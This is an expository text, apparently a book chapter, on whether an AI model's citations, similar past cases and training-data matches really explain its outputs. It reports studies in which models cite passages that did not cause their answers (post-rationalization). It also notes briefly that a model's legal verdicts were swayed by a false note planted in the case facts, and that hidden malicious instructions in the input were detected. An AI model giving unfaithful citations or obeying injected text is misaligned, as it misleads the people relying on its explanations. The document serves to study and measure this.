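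A single neuron's label usually explains little about a decision. For each of a classifier's predictions, Oikarinen and Weng tried to guess the predicted class from only the label of the neuron that contributed most. They guessed correctly for 10.28 percent of images, compared with 3.36 and 2.31 percent using labels from two earlier methods. They had not expected a high figure, because the top contributing neuron often has a role quite different from recognising the class.

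Gong and colleagues steered their models by swapping concepts. Without changing the sentence, they removed the direction of the concept it required from the activations and added the direction of the concept from its paired sentence. The paired sentence's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. When they added the new direction without removing the old one, it appeared in 20.1 to 58.3 percent, compared with 1.7 to 4.8 percent for random directions of the same size.

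Removing the old direction without adding a new one left the original answer in the top ten in only 29.6 to 43.2 percent of trials, compared with about 90 percent or more after the random additions. This is good evidence that the models use something along these directions. But the researchers already knew which concept each sentence required, so the experiment is better evidence for the vectors than for the phrases a search would return. Anyone who retrieves a phrase for an unfamiliar decision would need to repeat the test with that phrase.

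## Do the passages a model cites show where its answer came from?

The searches described so far match phrases to a network's activations. The kind most people encounter matches passages to a question or an answer and shows the passages as citations.

Suppose the bank's loan model uses retrieval-augmented generation. A search program adds five passages from the bank's files to the model's input, along with the woman's form, and the model writes: "We can't approve this loan because your repayments are above our limit (passage 2)." Passage 2 is the policy line "Repayments may not exceed 40 percent of income". She checks it and finds that her repayments, at 43 percent, are above the limit. But the model refused her because of the mistyped year of birth, and would have refused her even without passage 2.

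*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to write it. Passage 2 is a good corroborative citation, but the applicant needs a contributive one.

Researchers were retrieving text to justify answers well before language models wrote answers with citations. In 2018, Peter Jansen and colleagues released WorldTree, a collection of school science-exam questions, each with its correct answer and a set of simple facts that together explain it. Later systems were given a question and its correct answer and tried to retrieve those facts. If the answer was "a copper spoon", they might have to find "copper is a metal" and "metals conduct heat". Because people had supplied the answer, the facts could explain why it was right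 but not how a model had reached it.

### Three ways to produce a citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, compare three procedures for producing an answer with citations:

- The model answers from what it learned in training, and a search program then looks for passages that support the answer.
- A search program finds passages, the model answers with those passages in its input, and a second search finds passages to cite.
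- A search program finds passages, and the model writes the answer and the citations together.

They call citations unfaithful by design if they come from a search run after the answer is written. The search program has only the finished text to work with. Such a search may return a passage that influenced the answer, but it would return the same passage even if the model had ignored it.

A model that writes its own citations at least has access to whatever its answer was based on, so the citations may be faithful. But this isn't guaranteed, because a model can cite a passage that didn't influence its answer, just as it can give a reason that didn't.

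Searching for citations after answering can nevertheless score better on standard tests, which measure whether the cited passages support the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared cited documents with a list of the right ones for each question, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing citations. Gemma 3 12B scored 18 on ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when it cited documents as it wrote, and 94 when it answered first and a search program added the citations. The ASQA questions came with fewer than two documents each on average, so the search program had little chance of choosing a wrong one. Searching afterwards also scored higher on biomedical questions (47 to 37) and on questions written by experts in many fields (83 to 42).

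Yeginbergen and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well a cited text supports a claim, so a high faithfulness score in a paper on citations may not measure whether the cited text caused the answer. They also found that 81.8 percent of citations on the biomedical questions went to the first two of five documents. The model may have chosen citations partly by position, as the shoppers did with the stockings, or it may have based its answers mostly on those two documents, in which case the citations do show where the answers came from.

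### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage was in the model's input, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement.

The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin", which it almost certainly learned in training. One passage in its input states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife passage would be wrong, because it doesn't support the answer. Citing the passage about the capital would be correct, but it would be faithful only if the model had used that passage to produce the answer. If the model answered from its training and then searched for a supporting passage, the citation is a post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which one happened.

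This definition is narrower than faithfulness for other explanations because it also requires the cited passage to support the statement. If a model misreads a passage about a 40-month limit and writes that the limit is 40 percent, citing that passage would correctly identify the cause of the mistake. The citation still wouldn't meet the definition, because the passage doesn't support the statement.

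The definition leads to two checks. If someone changes the relevant information in a cited passage, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the check with irrelevant text on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages. The model answered real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase. As in the hint tests of self-explanations, they planted a known influence and looked for its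 effect.

The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when that passage was chosen at random. It did so in 55 percent of cases when the original answer had cited the passage for something else, and in 57 percent when the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it.

The experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. Ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful. The same phrase attracted citations much more often in passages on the right subject than in random ones (57 percent compared with 12 percent), which suggests that the model wasn't just matching words.

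### A control without planting

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. Their version, which they call the planting probe, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite. They always choose the four words with the most letters.
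3. The model answers again, and a program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article on him, which confirms the answer. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

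On Natural Questions, the set that Wallat and colleagues had used, this happened to 52 of 371 sentences, or 14.0 percent. To find out how much of that the planted words had caused, Khan and Bhuyan calculated

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted).

For this variant the second term is zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes its original answer again. The researchers chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it for this sentence. The effect is therefore 14.0 − 0 = 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10.4 to 17.8.

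Two other question sets based on Wikipedia gave rates of 9.1 and 14.8 percent, while one based on other web pages gave only 2.9 percent. That set also had longer answers, so Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference lowered the rate. One model can evidently have very different rates on different material.

They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. I don't think the probe can show this, because it measures how many citations can be moved by planting four words. Some of the citations that moved may have been faithful before the planting. Some that didn't move may have stayed because the original passage contained even more of the answer's words, which would also be a shallow reason for citing it.

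Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another difficulty. Once altered, the passage does contain words from the answer, and the prompt told the model to use only the passages, so the model might sometimes cite the altered passage because it is following that instruction. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It fits the Ledger case poorly, since "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a cartoon plot doesn't answer the question.

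### How a rate of 84 percent became a negative effect

The control matters most when the researchers plant the words in a passage the original answer already cited for a different sentence. The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Where the words go | What counts | With planting | Without planting | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage the answer didn't cite | A citation for the same sentence | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
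| Passage from another question | A citation for the same sentence | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | A citation for the same sentence | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

In the last row, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases, but this high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. The researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited, so without any planted words the rate was 100 percent, and any change to the answer could only lower it. Across the four sets of questions, the rate with planting was 79 to 90 percent, an effect of −10 to −21 points. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the effect was positive again, at 11 to 20 points.

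The control for passages from another question required new runs, because swapping in such a passage might attract citations by itself. Without planted words, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The 57 percent for Command R+ and the 14 percent for Qwen have different denominators, so they don't show that the larger model is worse. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the new answer repeated the planted phrase, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Over all cases, the figure for Command R+ would have been between 36 and 40 percent.

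Other differences probably account for some of the remaining gap. Command R+ marks the exact phrase each citation belongs to, so Wallat and colleagues could plant that phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan planted whichever four words were longest. In Wallat and colleagues' examples, one phrase can also have several citations, so the model can add an altered passage to the list. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The models also differ in size and training, and nobody has run both through the same version of the test.

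### Rewarding correct answers

Some models learn to search, read and answer through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether three such models also learn to cite the passages they used. All three were trained from the same Qwen model, so any difference from it would come from the training.

On Natural Questions, the three trained models followed the planted words in 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 percent of cases, compared with 14.0 percent for the original model. Only one of the 12 comparisons across the four sets of questions was statistically significant, and in that one the trained model did worse, at 5.9 percent against 2.9 for the original. The experiment could detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

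This is what one would expect, because the reward is the same whichever passage the model cites. But the test was unfamiliar to the trained models, which had learned to run their own searches over several turns and here received five fixed passages. One of them replied "I don't know" to as many as 52 percent of the questions in a set, so its rate comes only from the questions it answered.

### Copying activations between two runs

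The planting experiments suggest that models sometimes cite by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda.") and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

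After the word "Kampala", the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. Its preference is the difference between the scores it gives to these two tokens. The researchers then used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run into the same place in the other and measuring how far the preference moves:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document).

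For example, the preference might be 6 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying an activation into the unrelated run raises the preference to 2, the score is (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5, which means the activation restored half of the tendency to cite.

The model's tendency to cite seems to depend on signals from several parts of the network at once. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of that tendency, but restoring single heads usually recovered only 10 to 30 percent.

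One of the strongest came from the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the activation at that word differed depending on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying this activation was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. If the model cited the document because it had taken "Kampala" from it, one would expect that activation to matter a great deal.

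The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, particularly the same name appearing in the document and the question. They could also change the citations largely independently of the answers. A 20 percent boost to the parts they had found restored over 90 percent of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were right.

This fits the Ledger example well, but the unrelated documents lacked both the name and the fact, so they can't show whether the name alone is enough. A document about Uganda's currency would have shown that. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't rule out that the two processes share some parts. A shallow cue will often lead to the right passage anyway, because a passage that names Uganda is usually the one that helped. All of these results come from one fairly small model given one document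 at a time.

### Swapping the legal authority

In law, an explanation is expected to name the rule or precedent behind a decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on the authority they name. These authorities appear in the models' reasoning and are not retrieved passages, but the question is the same. The researchers required seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers.

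For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the researchers kept the facts the same but asked about a different article of the Convention, for example Article 3 (torture) instead of Article 8 (private life). They made similar swaps for US Supreme Court cases and for clauses in confidentiality agreements. The fourth task was to choose which of five holdings fits an excerpt from a US court decision. For this task, they replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

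| Task | What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights and US Supreme Court | Article or area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
| Choosing a holding | Name of the precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

A model shouldn't always change its verdict, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. For the confidentiality agreements, the researchers also looked at the 12 cases per model where the two obligations have different correct answers. A model that applied both correctly would change its verdict every time. The models changed theirs in 50.0 to 66.7 percent of these cases. Some of the failures may have been mistakes in applying the obligation, but the verdicts depended on it less than the explanations implied.

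Some verdicts would have changed even without a swap. Merely rewording the question about Article 8 changed the verdict in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases, while swapping the article changed it in 31.0 to 58.6 percent.

The numbers for precedents are the lowest and the hardest to interpret. The excerpt around a precedent's name often contains enough to identify the right holding, so the name may have been redundant. A lawyer given the same excerpt might not need it either. Each result also comes from about 30 cases, too few to rank the models.

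Sadhu and colleagues also added a false note to the facts of European cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models found one 73.3 to 96.4 percent of the time, which Sadhu and colleagues treat as their most consistent finding. But in at least half of those cases, each model had already found a violation without the note. The verdict differed from the model's original verdict in only 18.5 to 41.4 percent of cases. That is still worrying, because a reader would see an explanation about Article 8 and might never notice the note.

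### Removing passages

An alternative to asking the model for citations is to remove passages from the input and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This measures contributive attribution directly. Removing one passage at a time is simple but slow if the input is long. ContextCite removes random combinations of sentences, and each sentence has a 50 percent chance of being kept.

Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the probability that the model writes the same statement as before. The method chooses weights so that

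ln [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, 32 runs were enough for an example with 98 sentences.

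Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less likely the statement became. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including semantic retrieval with the statement as the query, on three sets of tasks. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite scored them highest more than 95 percent of the time. A false note like the one in the legal experiment should therefore be fairly easy to catch.

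A passage can support a statement and still get a low score. If the model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the passage about it barely changes the answer. The low score is then correct, although users may find it odd. Tracing the statement to the training data requires other methods.

Removal works less well when two passages contain the same information. Suppose two of the bank's documents give the 40 percent limit. The model writes its sentence about the limit with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of them, and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either document leaves the probability at 0.9, so a test that removes one at a time gives both a score of zero. The same problem came up with the mistyped year of birth and the debts, when either would have been enough for a refusal.

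ContextCite does better, because about a quarter of its runs leave out both documents. The log-odds are 2.2 with at least one document and −2.2 with neither. Without the push towards zero, the best weights are 2.2 for each document, with b = −1.1. Both documents now get credit, but the fitted formula gets the probabilities wrong:

| Documents left in | Actual probability | Probability from the formula |
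|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Only one | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Removing one document makes no difference, although the formula predicts that it would. The problem gets worse with more copies. If five documents give the same limit, each one matters only in the runs that leave out the other four, which is one run in 16. Its weight falls to about 0.27, and the fitting procedure may well reduce that to zero. The method could then report that no document mattered, even though together they produced the sentence.

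Cohen-Wang and colleagues raise this failure as a possibility but don't measure how often it occurs. They suggest setting aside a few runs to check whether the formula predicts them, which would detect the failure but not fix it. I expect it to be common in a bank's files, where the same rule may appear in a policy, a leaflet and a staff manual.

Dependence between sentences causes two smaller problems. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it. Removing a sentence that introduces a person can also make "he" in the next sentence refer to somebody else. The method also takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel.

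### What citations do to readers

Readers can't run removal tests, so they have to judge citations by looking at them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants saw AI-written search results with or without reference links and rated how much they trusted the results. Links increased trust equally whether or not they were valid. The increase was larger among people with less education.

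In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Citations picked at random from other people's questions also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Random citations may have done worse here than in Li and Aral's experiment because participants could hover over a citation's number to see the page's address, which made an unrelated page easy to notice.

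Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but together they checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Participants had no way of knowing that even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. The researchers had taken the chatbot's finished answer and searched the web for pages that matched it.

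Users don't seem to check references often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of several chat assistants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time, yet were mostly very satisfied.

Many citations also fail to support the sentence they belong to, and ordinary users don't seem to mind. *Search Arena* (2025) used people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate how much each kind of citation added to an answer's appeal. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. This affects more than the individual reader, because developers train models on such choices.

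Researchers are more demanding about citations. When they compared answers to questions about scientific literature in *SciArena* (2025), they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that the researchers favoured a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. The effects were small, at 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points respectively for a typical difference between two answers. Four language models that judged the same pairs favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although they couldn't open any of the sources.

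Citations help people who use them to check facts. In a study of software that extracts data from documents, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who saw retrieved passages judged the truth of answers about as well as those who had the full source text. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. These are good reasons to provide citations, but they concern whether an answer is true, not where it came from. The loan applicant can open passage 2 and confirm every word of it, but to find out whether the passage affected her refusal, the bank would have to run her form again without it.

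## Do similar training texts or past cases explain a prediction?

A cited passage is in the model's input, so the bank can delete it and run the form again. Training examples are harder to test because they shaped the numbers inside the network before the woman applied, and none of them is in the input when the model rejects her application.

Suppose a bank shows a rejected applicant the record of an earlier applicant it turned down and tells her that her case is similar. She may take this to mean only that the two applications look alike, or she may conclude that the model rejected her because it had learned from that record. A similarity search can support the first claim, but the second is much stronger and needs evidence that the model would have decided differently without that record in its training data.

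### Similar according to which model?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) traces explanation by example to a suggestion that Caruana and colleagues made in 1999. The method compares the model's activations for a new case with those for past cases at a hidden layer (one between the input and the output), and returns the past cases with the closest activations. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) applies this to a network that classifies heartbeats. The last hidden layer represents each heartbeat as 32 numbers, and users see the training heartbeats whose numbers are closest to those of the new one, so they can check whether these mostly belong to one class.

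The program could instead compare the cases with an embedding from some unrelated model. With invented numbers, the two searches might score two of the bank's earlier refusals like this:

| Earlier applicant | Similarity in an outside embedding | Similarity in the loan model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments 44 percent of income, born 1990 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Repayments 15 percent of income, year of birth typed as 1897 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

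Searching with the outside embedding returns the applicant with high debts, because the two forms mostly match. If the search uses the loan model's activations instead, it returns the applicant with the impossible birth year, which is a much better clue to why the model made its decision.

The outside search would return the same record if the bank replaced its model with one that made random decisions. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) tests for this problem by comparing the ranking of training examples before and after randomising the network's parameters. Rankings based on the raw inputs didn't change, because they don't use the network. Most rankings that used the network changed completely, as they should, but a few stayed much the same on some datasets. A search therefore needs to use the target model, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the neighbours reflect what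 the model learned.

Even when a past case is a good match, it doesn't show what the two cases have in common. The applicant with the 1897 birth year may also share the woman's postcode, and she would have to guess whether the year or the postcode mattered. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) suggests checking whether cases with the same nearest example also get the same prediction. If two applicants both match the 1897 record but the model approves one and refuses the other, the record explains neither decision. The paper also notes that people can't easily confirm that an example is the nearest one without access to the whole collection, and a bank won't give an applicant that access.

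Some classifiers determine their output by a vote among similar cases, so those cases are part of the computation. An ordinary neural network does not retrieve anything when it computes its output.

### Similar scans in medicine

In hospitals, a radiologist can mark part of a scan and have a program search the archive for scans with a similar pattern, which it returns with what is known about each patient. *Mind the gap*, a review of these systems, warns that even a very similar scan can mislead unless a reliable test, such as a biopsy, confirmed that patient's diagnosis.

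Similarity is hard to define here too. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes a "semantic gap" between the features a program extracts from an image and what the image means to a doctor. Doctors also disagree about which images are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the similarity of retrieved chest scans, and one gave the top two scores to 76.4 percent of them, the other to 53.2 percent.

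*RadIR* (2025) uses radiologists' written reports to define which scans are similar, separately for each part of the body. For a man with enlarged breast tissue on both sides, it found another patient with the same condition, while an earlier program, CT-CLIP, returned a woman.

The evidence that similar scans help doctors is promising but limited. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, two trainees and an expert diagnosed lung diseases from the scans of 28 patients. For the half used to measure accuracy, they were correct 53.6 percent of the time with the search program and 35.7 percent without it, a difference the study calls a trend. With the program, they spent 50 seconds less on the scan itself and 50 seconds more looking things up. They saw the same patients in both sessions, so memory may account for part of the improvement.

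*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* reports a far larger effect. Three novices diagnosed 18, 28 and 44 percent of 50 scans correctly without the system, and 84, 82 and 90 percent with it. But the system also contained a textbook and let readers narrow the list by clinical details, so it's unclear how much the similar scans contributed.

In both studies, the scans helped a doctor make the diagnosis. If a hospital added a separate diagnostic model, the search would return the same scans whether the model answered pneumonia or sarcoidosis. Showing those scans beside the model's answer would wrongly make them look like the model's reasons.

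### Exact matches with the training text

For a language model, the past cases are the documents it learned from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that compares an answer from one of the open OLMo models with that model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
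2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each one.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

An index makes the matching fast. It lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. To find the longest match that starts at a given word, the program looks up the answer from that word on. The longest match is always next to the place where that text would belong in the index. Tracing an answer takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

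In the second step, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. Three tokens with frequencies of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 give 10⁻⁹, while five common tokens at 0.02 each give 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the shorter stretch with rarer tokens ranks higher.

In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The system highlights the phrase and shows documents that contain it. The user can often open the original web page to judge how reliable it is.

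Liu and colleagues chose exact matches because they assumed that documents containing them are likely to be influential. But they warn that users shouldn't interpret these documents as causes of the answer, or even as supporting evidence or citations. The warning is justified because the model might have learned about the Space Needle from hundreds of pages that word it differently, and a page can contain the matching words while arguing that they are false.

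The system can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, so longer extracts split into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

Matches may also do little to explain a decision if they are in other parts of the answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to an OLMo model's moral judgements, 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the reasoning, 12 percent in the explanation and about 1 percent in the judgement itself. That low share isn't surprising, since a judgement is probably only a few words long, but it leaves little matching text for tracing the judgement to training data.

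### Estimating the effect of a training example

Influence functions address the causal question directly. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Let z be a training example, z′ the output to explain and N the number of training examples. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then leaving z out of training would change the loss on z′ by roughly

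(1/N) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example. It has one entry for each of the model's parameters (the numbers set in training), giving how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. A training step on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
- ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products shows whether learning from z also makes z′ more likely.
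- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a single example can move the parameters further there.

For a model with two parameters, let ∇L(z′) = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (3, −1), and suppose H⁻¹ multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 2. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 × (−1) = 1. Removing z from 1,000 training examples would raise the loss on z′ by about 0.001, so z slightly favoured that output. Without H⁻¹, the product would be 5.

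The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that this is usually false for neural networks, since training often stops early and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard fixes also change what the formula estimates. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore treat influence as a measure of how the model would change if an example were given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

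Large models require much cruder approximations. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a smaller table estimated from the gradients. Its method, TrackStar, also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection and scales it to length 1. The compressed gradients for 365 million training passages still took up 87 terabytes.

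After the scaling, a passage's score is the cosine similarity between its corrected gradient and the output's. The score can rank passages but no longer estimates how much the loss would change. At this scale, finding influential passages is also a nearest-neighbour search, but it uses the target model's gradients instead of embeddings.

### Training the model again

The direct test is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models. Testing every example this way would take one training run each. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that this takes too much compute to be practical, and that even a version with fewer runs, which removes random subsets, needs hundreds.

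Removing one training page can also be uninformative. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing one will hardly change the prediction, just as removing one of two documents with the bank's 40 percent limit left the answer unchanged. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, possibly by more than the effect of removing one page.

Researchers therefore remove groups of examples from the training data of small models. Dai and colleagues used influence to find which sentences had taught a 67-million-parameter model 15 points of grammar, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" to refer to "most adults". For each point, they set aside sentences that contained the construction itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 percent of the data), and trained the model again. On every point, accuracy fell further than after removing similar random sentences,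 by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less. They tested each point with five versions of the model, so removing the influential sentences alone took 75 training runs.

Estimates can be very accurate on a small scale. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested a method that follows a small model step by step through a limited stretch of training. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with the results of retraining (0.995 out of 1). But *Small edits, large models* (2026) warns that scores from this kind of method depend on the order of the training documents, so one run may not be enough.

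Researchers often don't run the direct test, which is to retrain the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for the kind of text that leads models to behave badly. It states that its search doesn't show that the documents it found caused the bad behavior, and that retraining was beyond the budget.

### Finding the fact or changing the answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with semantic retrieval using a text embedding model called Gecko. Neither of these two searches uses the target model. They used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in, and searched all of their 8-billion-parameter model's training data.

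The researchers first checked whether any of a method's top ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence without retraining from scratch, they gave the finished model one extra training step on a single passage, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and averaged this increase over the top ten.

| Search method | Facts with a passage that states them | Average rise in the answer's probability |
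|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The searches based on words and meaning were much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but much worse at finding text that changes the prediction. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for the sentences TrackStar chose.

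Some of TrackStar's results show how the model may have reached its answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage TrackStar retrieved was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model might be guessing from associations between names and nationalities when it doesn't know the person. A biography of Shumye would have supported the answer better, but it might have explained less about how the model reached it.

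The extra training step favours TrackStar somewhat, because both the step and TrackStar's score depend on gradients at the end of training. If a passage mattered early in training but the finished model has nothing more to learn from it, it would get a low score and the extra step would have little effect.

### What later experiments found

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran a stronger test by retraining a small language model (300 million parameters) that had learned facts from about 1.56 million examples. They picked 50 of those facts and removed 11,522 examples chosen in different ways. EK-FAC in the table is another approximation of influence functions.

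| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All those that state one of the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 |
| Improved EK-FAC's choices | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example that stated a fact did less damage than removing the most influential examples, most of which didn't state it. This confirms Chang and colleagues' main finding without relying on the extra training step. The difference arises partly because the influential examples also taught the model how to answer that type of question. Removing the examples the improved method chose lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 14 points.

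The improvement came from correcting a weakness in the usual gradient. If the model gives a token probability p, then

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) ∇(−ln [p / (1 − p)]).

The left side is the usual gradient for that token. At p = 0.99 it is only 1 percent of the gradient on the right, so a word the model has learned well barely counts, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues used the gradient on the right and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with invented facts, the share of correct documents the search found rose from 1 to 100 percent.

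BM25's advantage at finding facts also depends on shared words. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the words no longer matched. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 then placed 31.3 percent of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 62.6 percent for the best gradient method. Simply comparing the model's activations placed 62.5 percent there, while one of the simpler gradient methods placed only 22.6 percent.

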